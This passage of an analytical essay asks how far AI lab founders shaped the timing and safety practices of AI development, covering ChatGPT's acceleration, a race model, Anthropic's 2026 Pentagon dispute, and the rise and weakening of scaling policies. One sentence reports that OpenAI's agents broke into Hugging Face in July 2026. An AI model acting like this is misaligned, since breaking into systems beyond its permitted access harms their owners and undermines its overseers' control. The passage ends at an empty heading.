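The other participant disputed the inference that earlier products meant earlier advanced AI. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for a few months, the leading labs would have continued their research, and they already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. Investors might also respond mainly to how capable the best visible system is, in which case GPT-4 would have attracted about as much money without a simpler product before it. The first participant thought that the effects would compound, because earlier products bring earlier investment and more talent, so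 3 to 5 months was if anything too low. The other participant replied that nearly all of these boosts would have come eventually, and that moving each of them forward by three months moves the final date forward by three months at most.

That limit seems right if the boosts are one-off events, such as a famous demonstration that brings in new investors, but not if the extra months of investment pay for something that permanently speeds up later research. It also matters whether language models come a roughly fixed time before more general AI. If they do, getting language models earlier brings general AI forward by about as much. If general AI depends on some unrelated discovery, an early ChatGPT only lengthens the interval between them.

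Guesses about a single product vary just as much. Of two people who argued about the release of ChatGPT, one estimated that it brought general AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks and the other by 8 to 16 weeks. A much larger estimate came from someone who argued, when OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were still the only companies seriously pursuing general AI, that closing all three might delay it by a few decades. They reasoned that people who believed in general AI had founded these labs when the idea was unfashionable and unprofitable, and that ordinary companies would have approached it slowly and indirectly. Many other companies have since joined in, so this argument is not a good guide to what closing the three labs would do now.

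One person in the debate about ChatGPT complained that people assign large effects to OpenAI's existence, Google's caution, Microsoft's money and the invention of the transformer, and that the total soon exceeds all the variation there is to explain. But for independent causes, the variances add up, not the sizes of the effects. If the date of some capability has a standard deviation of three years, nine independent causes could each contribute a standard deviation of one year, because 9 × 1² = 3². A single cause that contributed three years would account for all the variation. So an effect of about a year is easy to reconcile with many other influences, while an effect of "at least a few years" requires either that OpenAI mattered far more than anything else or that the date could have varied very widely.

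### The overhang reply

Even if OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by years, an overhang might have let a lab that started later reach more advanced AI at about the same date. Paul Christiano, who did safety research at OpenAI, says that in OpenAI's first years the overhang was a fairly common argument for scaling early. In hindsight, he thinks the effect was real.

The size of the effect depends on how fast a late starter can increase its spending, which a simple model with assumed numbers makes clear. Suppose that a capability needs 10,000 times the computing power of the largest training run at the outset. The same money buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year throughout. Spending on the largest run is flat until scaling starts and then grows 3x a year, so computing power grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2x a year. If scaling starts now, the wait is

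ln(10,000) ÷ ln(4.2) = 6.4 years

If scaling starts three years later, better hardware alone has provided a factor of 1.4³ = 2.7 by then. The remaining factor of about 3,640 takes another 5.7 years, so the capability arrives after 8.7 years, which is 2.3 years later than it would have without the delay.

Now suppose that the late starter's spending grows 10x a year, because by then the potential is obvious and rich companies invest quickly. Computing power then grows 14x a year, and the remaining increase takes 3.1 years. The capability arrives after 6.1 years, slightly earlier than if scaling had started at once. The table also shows when an intermediate capability that needs 100 times the original computing power would arrive, and includes a case in which late spending grows 5x a year.

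| Scaling starts | Growth in spending | Years to 100x | Years to 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3x a year | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Three years later | 3x a year | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Three years later | 5x a year | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Three years later | 10x a year | 4.4 | 6.1 |

In the last row, the intermediate capability still arrives more than a year late, but the advanced one does not. If that row is right, OpenAI could have greatly changed the date of ChatGPT without changing the date of much more powerful systems. People would also have had less time to learn from the weaker systems, because the interval between the two capabilities shrinks from 3.2 years to 1.7. Altman has defended starting early on the grounds that an earlier and slower transition gives people more time to adapt.

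In this model, nearly all of the catching up comes from the assumption that late spending grows much faster than early spending. Late spending would have to grow about 7.9x a year to remove the delay completely. Stored-up hardware contributes little, despite the name "overhang". If chips had not improved at all during the three-year wait, the last row would still give 6.5 years.

In the last row of the table, spending on the largest run rises about 1,300-fold in 3.1 years, or roughly 10x a year, so a run that cost $1 million at the start would be followed by one that cost $1.3 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data from a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the growth in spending on computing at 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. Much faster growth is possible from a small base. According to the critical essay, the researchers who scaled GPT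 increased computing power 10,000-fold over three years, or more than 20x a year, but those first models were cheap. Google or Microsoft could afford a $1.3 billion run, but its executives would have to be willing to approve each step without several years of revenue from earlier models. Hao's account of how they behaved between 2020 and 2022 suggests that they might not have been.

A late starter would also need people who know how to train such models. When other groups tried to match GPT-3, a shortage of computing power held them back most, followed by a shortage of this expertise. Some of this expertise comes only from training progressively larger models, which a late starter would not have done.

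The critics' main reply is that the boom sped up investment in chips. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia increased production to meet the demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Without the boom these companies would have spent less, although nobody can say how much less, and a company that started late would have found fewer factories and data centres ready.

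In the model, this matters mainly because it limits how quickly anyone can buy chips. Slower improvement in the chips themselves has little effect on the result. If shortages hold late growth in spending to 5x a year, advanced AI takes 7.2 years to arrive and a delay of about ten months remains. Shortages would also raise prices, so each dollar would buy less. An overhang probably cancels part of the pioneer's effect on advanced AI, but canceling all of it requires an unusually fast surge of spending in an industry that nobody had yet built up.

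### How long one lab stays ahead

The leading labs are much closer together now than OpenAI and its rivals were in 2020. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of language models' capability and records which model scores highest at any time. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4's, at 98 days.

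If a leading lab disappeared today, the delay to AI progress might be roughly seven weeks. Its rivals would probably reach the same level within weeks or a few months, so one founder's absence would now have only a small direct effect on timing. The remaining labs might also work less urgently with one fewer competitor, which would indirectly add to the delay.

The real figure is somewhat longer than seven weeks, for two reasons. First, Epoch counts models rather than companies, so one OpenAI model replacing another counts as a change of leader. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and o1 for the next 98, so the company led for more than six months straight. Second, Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader. It estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points in seven weeks, while the confidence interval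 for GPT-5's score runs from 147 to 156. Counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites figures showing that rivals took a long time to match GPT-4 and that competition has become much fiercer since. The long delay fits the case for a large timing effect, because OpenAI's best model stayed ahead for almost a year even after ChatGPT had made the commercial value of language models plain and while Google and Anthropic were both trying to catch up.

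None of this limits how much removing OpenAI in 2018, before GPT-2 existed, could have delayed AI. A company that overtakes a rival after seven weeks already has the staff and the chips, and knows from the rival's success that the approach works. All 17 changes of leader took place among companies that had seen GPT-3 and ChatGPT succeed. Epoch's public index can't show how long they would have waited if nobody had gone first, because it doesn't score any models from before 2023.

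## The case that competition and governments decide both

Those who doubt that founders matter much argue that when the leading labs are only weeks apart, a rival can almost immediately fill the opening left by a founder who holds back a product or turns away a customer. The lab that holds back loses money, staff or contracts. Over time it either shrinks relative to its rivals or starts behaving as they do, so the surviving labs eventually look alike, whoever founded them. Competition also decides when AI arrives, because if one lab slows down, another sets the pace.

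On this view, founders may be sincere and may have full authority over their companies, but they hold to their convictions only while doing so requires little sacrifice. A government that wants something badly enough can make that sacrifice much larger.

### Selection, imitation and state demand

Selection can change an industry even if no lab changes its practices. Suppose that labs with a costly safety rule start with half of the industry's revenue and double it every year, while the other labs triple theirs. After five years, the labs with the rule have grown 32-fold, and none has gone bankrupt or dropped the rule, but their share of revenue has fallen to 12 percent.

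The result reverses if the rule helps a lab more than it hurts, for instance by attracting researchers who would otherwise go elsewhere. Failures among firms that changed their model in the Stanford study suggest that selection can also protect what founders set up. Selection is slow when there are few labs and their backers can wait.

Imitation works faster, because a lab can copy a rival without first losing to it, as Google copied OpenAI's bet on scale after ChatGPT. Labs can also lower their standards to match rivals, and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate may be an example. But imitation doesn't determine which lab the others copy. If they all copy one founder's practice, that founder has had a very large effect. Imitation therefore supports the sceptics only if labs copy speed more readily than caution. That is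 plausible, since speed wins customers, but it needs evidence.

A government can change every lab at once by regulating them, buying from them on its own conditions, or compelling them by law. This moves decisions from founders to a few officials. Founders can become unimportant as a result, but the outcome is still not inevitable, because the officials also have personal views and might have chosen differently.

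These mechanisms produce different patterns. Under selection, each lab's practices stay the same while market shares change. Under imitation, a lab changes its practices soon after a rival succeeds with different ones. Under state demand, several labs change their practices shortly after an official order, including labs that were doing well.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far rival teams would cut their precautions if each wanted to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Because a team can only move faster by taking fewer precautions, it sets its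 speed and its safety with a single choice.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For example, two teams might know each other's capabilities, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, with enmity set at 0.5. If A takes complete precautions, its score is −0.1, and B can beat it with any safety level below 0.7. Winning is then worth almost 0.7 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.5, so B cuts its precautions. A then cuts its own to stay ahead, B cuts again, and so on.

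The teams stop cutting safety when A's has fallen to 0.6. To win, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, for a payoff of less than 0.3. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B lets A win, with a 40 percent risk of disaster. In general, the leading team's safety is the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk is 70 percent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, A can take complete precautions and still win.

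The case where no team knows any capability, including its own, needs a different calculation. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds ε of risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

With two teams and µ and enmity both at 1, safety and the risk of disaster are each 0.5. The table gives the risk for this and other cases with µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas and averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

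| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every column, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with µ = 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team taking large risks is less likely to win. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. AI labs today can follow each other's progress through published test scores, so their situation is closer to the last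 column than to the first.

Founders have a good deal of influence in the model because enmity depends on who leads each team. With two teams and no information, halving enmity removes the risk. Altman's remark in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first expresses some enmity in this sense. Founding a lab also adds a team, and going from two teams to three, with enmity at 1 and no information, raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent. Enmity would then have to fall by a third in all three teams to bring the risk back to 50 percent.

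The paper gives every team the same enmity, but in the example of A and B, only B's affects the result. A's safety depends on how much B minds losing, however generous A's leader is. A founder who wouldn't mind a rival's success therefore makes the race safer mainly when their own team is in second place. This is a problem for founders who hope to make AI safer by leading the race.

A sceptic can also reply that founders' hostility to rivals comes more from the job than from their personalities. Investors lose money when a rival wins, and a government may see a foreign lab's success as a threat. Even if a founder didn't mind losing, the board or a ministry might soon object.

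The model probably overstates the pressure on real labs, because it has one race, one prize and no regulator, and it treats precautions purely as a disadvantage. Real labs compete over many successive AI models and can fall behind on one without losing everything. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru AI* that Anthropic has recently added six weeks of safety work to each new model, even though its American rivals are often only months away. Nobody has measured µ or e for real labs, so the percentages are useful for comparing cases but not as forecasts.

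### Anthropic's refusal

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is a good test of what one founder's refusal can change. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The usage policy for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

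In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

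Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

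Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, a label officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes.

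Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier, but ruled that it could not punish a company for its views. She also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department had tried to continue negotiating after the formal designation.

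The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that it would design the model to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they thought the statute's application depended on the company's conduct, not its motives. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

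On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had still not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

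The dispute was partly about who decides, not only about the two uses. In a February statement quoted by WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later described a broader conflict. In Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complains that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that only two restrictions remained.

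### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal hurt its business to some extent, as we would expect if costly restraint shrinks a lab. It had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, although it was asking a court to stop the measures at the time.

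Yet Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that any expensive refusal ruins a frontier lab. It is weaker evidence that restraint costs little, because Anthropic might have raised more if it had signed. Judge Lin's injunction also helped by suspending the government-wide ban within a month, so investors never saw what the full measures would have done. A lab in a country where judges could not overrule the defence ministry might have fared much worse.

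### One supplier or everyone's terms

On one reading of the dispute, the refusal changed who supplied the state but not what the state could get. The department had a deal with a replacement within hours. It also kept using Claude during the transition, including for its bombing campaign in Iran, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March. By September, it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On this reading, Amodei was hard to replace, since many chief executives would have signed under such a threat, but his unusual choice only inconvenienced the department for about seven months because his company was easy to replace.

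The other reading is that Anthropic's refusal changed what other labs could ask for. In July OpenAI published principles for its existing defence work. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two exclusions are close to the limits that lost Anthropic its contracts. After publicly breaking with Anthropic, the Pentagon may have needed another supplier too urgently to insist on all its terms. OpenAI also had to consider its own staff, some of whom joined Google employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic.

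But OpenAI might have asked for these limits anyway, and they may not restrict the department much. Hegseth's January rule required every AI contract to allow any lawful use. OpenAI's exclusions could fit that rule if they cover only what the law already forbids, or if the department decides what counts as a breach. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. OpenAI said in its statement that companies should inform such decisions, "not make them alone", which suggests it did not seek the veto the department had objected to.

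The refusal may also have made it harder for the next lab to ask for limits. If the September ruling stands, the department will have grounds to exclude any supplier that builds restrictions into a model, whatever the supplier's motives. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling would presumptively extend the law to every government contractor. Judge Lin's decision, by contrast, protects a company that explains its refusal in public. Until the appeals are over, it won't be clear whether Amodei strengthened or weakened other founders' bargaining position.

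On present evidence, it seems more likely that Anthropic's refusal changed the department's supplier but not its access to AI. The department's need for a substitute is well documented, but the claim that OpenAI got better terms because of Anthropic rests mainly on the order of events.

The department found a substitute for Claude because rivals were close behind. It was more flexible about Mythos, a later Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In April, with Judge Lin's injunction in force, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" because of these abilities. So a founder whose lab is ahead may be able to set terms that a founder in a close race cannot. However, the median lead in recent years has been about seven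 weeks, and the department allowed itself six months to replace Claude. At that pace, a supplier that is ahead when it refuses will usually lose its lead before the government finishes replacing it.

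## Safety teams and scaling policies

Safety teams and scaling policies are a better test of whether a founder's choices spread and survive than Amodei's refusal, which was one decision by one company. They are ongoing practices that other labs can copy and later managers can drop. It is also easier to trace who started them, because the labs published their policies and several staff members have explained why they left.

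### OpenAI's safety researchers

Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI* that OpenAI has employed many "AGI safety" researchers since its founding. They looked for ways to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work. Altman had put safety into the plan in 2015, but employees did much to shape the research. These employees included Christiano, Irving and Dario Amodei, who recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that his involvement in the subject goes back to 2016.

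Around the end of 2020, Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Early in 2021, OpenAI hired Jan Leike from DeepMind to lead its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's safety work continued after the departures because another lab had already trained someone who could lead it.

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team under Leike and Sutskever to work out how to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If the total tripled every year, that share would fall below 1 percent in three years.

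OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April and is a critic of the company, told Goldman in August that, by his count, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety there remained. He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up", though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so the research continued after the team closed. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record on safety.

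OpenAI then set up a committee to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, which is different from researching how to control future systems. Work on the risks of current models has done better. OpenAI came first for assessing the risks of its models in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI seems readier to put resources into safety work on models it is about to use or sell than into research on systems that don't exist yet.

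The Stanford study of start-ups found that early practices last much better while a founder remains chief executive. Altman has remained in charge at OpenAI apart from a few days in November 2023, but the superalignment team depended on another founder, Sutskever, and ended when he left.

### Safety teams at other labs

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. Researchers such as Irving had been moving between labs for years, which probably helps explain why the leading labs study similar problems. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with a substantial record of safety research, but finds it unclear who inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

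Meta took up AI safety later. LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, considered talk of AI's threat to humanity overhyped, and the Institute's reviewers noted only recently that the company is starting to engage with such risks. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The result for xAI counts against the view that a founder's beliefs settle a lab's practices. Musk, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, helped found both xAI and OpenAI. Perhaps his co-founders and the early employees mattered more to OpenAI's safety work than he did. Or perhaps a lab that starts in 2023, years behind its rivals, has less time for such work whoever runs it. We cannot tell from this comparison which explanation is right, but under either one, we can infer little about a lab's safety team from the fact that Musk helped found the lab.

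### How a scaling policy works

A safety team can advise a lab to hold back a model, but the lab's managers can ignore the advice. A scaling policy is meant to settle in advance when the lab will hold back. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. Under its proposal, a lab states which test results would mean it is unsafe to continue, which protections it needs, how it will run the tests, what it will do if its protections fall short, and how outsiders can check that it has kept its commitments.

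One of METR's examples is a model that could help build a bioweapon. The developer would need safeguards reliable enough that no user could get this help, and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights. It would not deploy the model, even internally, without those safeguards. If its security fell short, it would protect the weights as well as it could and develop no further models with that ability until its security improved.

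Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. A program that only plays chess is level 1. A level 2 model may give instructions for a bioweapon, but they are too unreliable to be useful or no better than a search engine's. A level 3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited degree.

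Reaching level 3 triggers stricter security and release rules. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert testers, trying hard to misuse it, found any meaningful risk of catastrophe. If the company's models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to write the rules for it before reaching level 3.

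The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the level 3 standard, the company developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. It switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy gave it a reason to make these safeguards stronger. The company may well have built some version of them anyway, since a bioweapon made with Claude's help would have been a disaster for it too.

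### Copying or parallel invention

Anthropic also says its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". The order of events is compatible with this account.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy on the 19th, METR its proposal on the 26th |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
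| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and 16 companies sign commitments in Seoul |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California adopts its frontier AI law, SB 53 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect |

Google DeepMind took eight months, which is longer than "a few". OpenAI took three, which is long enough to imitate a document, but it had already announced in October 2023 that it was developing such a policy. The first organization to publish also may not have had the idea first. Anthropic published a week before METR, but it thanked METR for originating the approach and said METR's framework had inspired its own. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content.

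The labs seem more likely to have drawn on a common source than to have invented the idea independently, as Ogburn and Thomas's inventors did, or simply copied it from Anthropic. They had a great deal of contact with each other. Christiano had come from OpenAI, and METR was consulting several parties about such policies before it published. Kokotajlo remembers a plan from 2022, at OpenAI and across the industry, to test for the long-term risks of AGI, get voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and use the results as a template for laws. He recalled this two years later, while accusing OpenAI of betraying the plan, but METR had described much the same plan in 2023.

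The wording is less informative. Anthropic has safety levels, OpenAI rates a model's capability as "high" or "critical", and Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels". These different names are weak evidence of separate work, because a company imitating a rival has good reason to rename things. Terms the labs share may have come from a third party. METR offers labs example drafts and advice alongside its index of *Published company policies*, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind use security levels from RAND, a research institute.

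Governments were also asking for such policies. Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the idea in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement of its policy for that government. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised governments they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs around the deadline the following February. This timing is what one would expect if companies were responding to government demand. But Mistral of France and Z.ai of China also signed, and neither had published a framework by June 2026.

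On this evidence, Anthropic probably brought scaling policies forward by three to eight months: three if OpenAI would have published in December 2023 anyway, and eight if it would have waited for the Seoul summit. Anthropic may have had almost no effect on how many labs have a policy today. A large part of its best-known effect on the character of AI development therefore looks like an effect on timing, though of a safety practice rather than a capability. Its influence on the content of later policies may have been more lasting, because officials had the concrete example of a lab already operating under one.

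Anthropic says the voluntary policies helped inform the rules in California, New York and the EU, which call on frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Such legal duties make it hard for a lab to withdraw its framework altogether, but leave the lab much freer to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped in 2023 that if other labs adopted its approach, they would compete to solve safety problems. Amodei now says he encourages this through recruitment. When candidates join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

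The mechanism is believable because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is describing his own success, he doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite a practice to show they fit Anthropic's culture, which would give rival companies a false impression of the practice's importance. A false impression could still lead a company to do something useful.

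Amodei also admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. This is a bad trade-off to thezvi, who thinks Anthropic's own standards are still woefully inadequate. Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race for more powerful AI as well as better safety, and Amodei concedes that a lab can raise standards without leading.

Combining some of the earlier guesses gives a sense of how close this bargain is. If Anthropic brought advanced AI forward by 3 to 5 months and scaling policies forward by 3 to 8, then relative to the capabilities they were meant to govern, the policies arrived between 2 months later and 5 months earlier than they otherwise would have. None of these numbers is reliable, and the estimate leaves out Anthropic's safety research and anything it did to improve other labs' policies. But it shows that the policies'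 earlier arrival is not enough to justify the strategy, and that most of the benefit would have to come from what they contain.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version did not lower any existing safeguard. But for more capable models, some measures that the old policy would have required of Anthropic, including a high standard of security against theft, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

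Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing these tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company, since RAND describes its top security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

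Competition was another reason. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument has some force because, when the median lead is about seven weeks, a lab that pauses alone for several months will fall behind while barely slowing the field.

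In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met at least one. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of its target.

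Critics and defenders disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was binding. In the comments, readers returned to an earlier essay on such commitments, which said labs would delay AI "if needed". One commenter thought it would be strange if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

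Anthropic's statement for the British government supports the critics. In it, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the company would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

METR had foreseen the difficulty. Its 2023 proposal let a lab continue if the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and the lab had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the lab would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 has a milder requirement, that the risk reports discuss any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and those it recommends to the industry.

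One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing makes it doubtful that Anthropic led the others. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. The reviewer's concern about incentives is sounder, because if four labs each promise to stop only when the other three stop, all four can carry on without breaking a promise.

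Only parts of the scaling policies lasted. Publishing a framework and testing for dangerous capabilities were relatively easy for a lab, and both practices spread and have continued. Promising to stop while rivals continued could make a lab lose its position, and all four labs that had made some form of this promise weakened it within about two and a half years. This is fairly good evidence for the sceptics' claim that competition wears away the most burdensome safety practices, although it concerns promises more than conduct. Anthropic, for example, delayed new models in November 2026 even though no pledge required it to, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes.

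### How far the labs still differ

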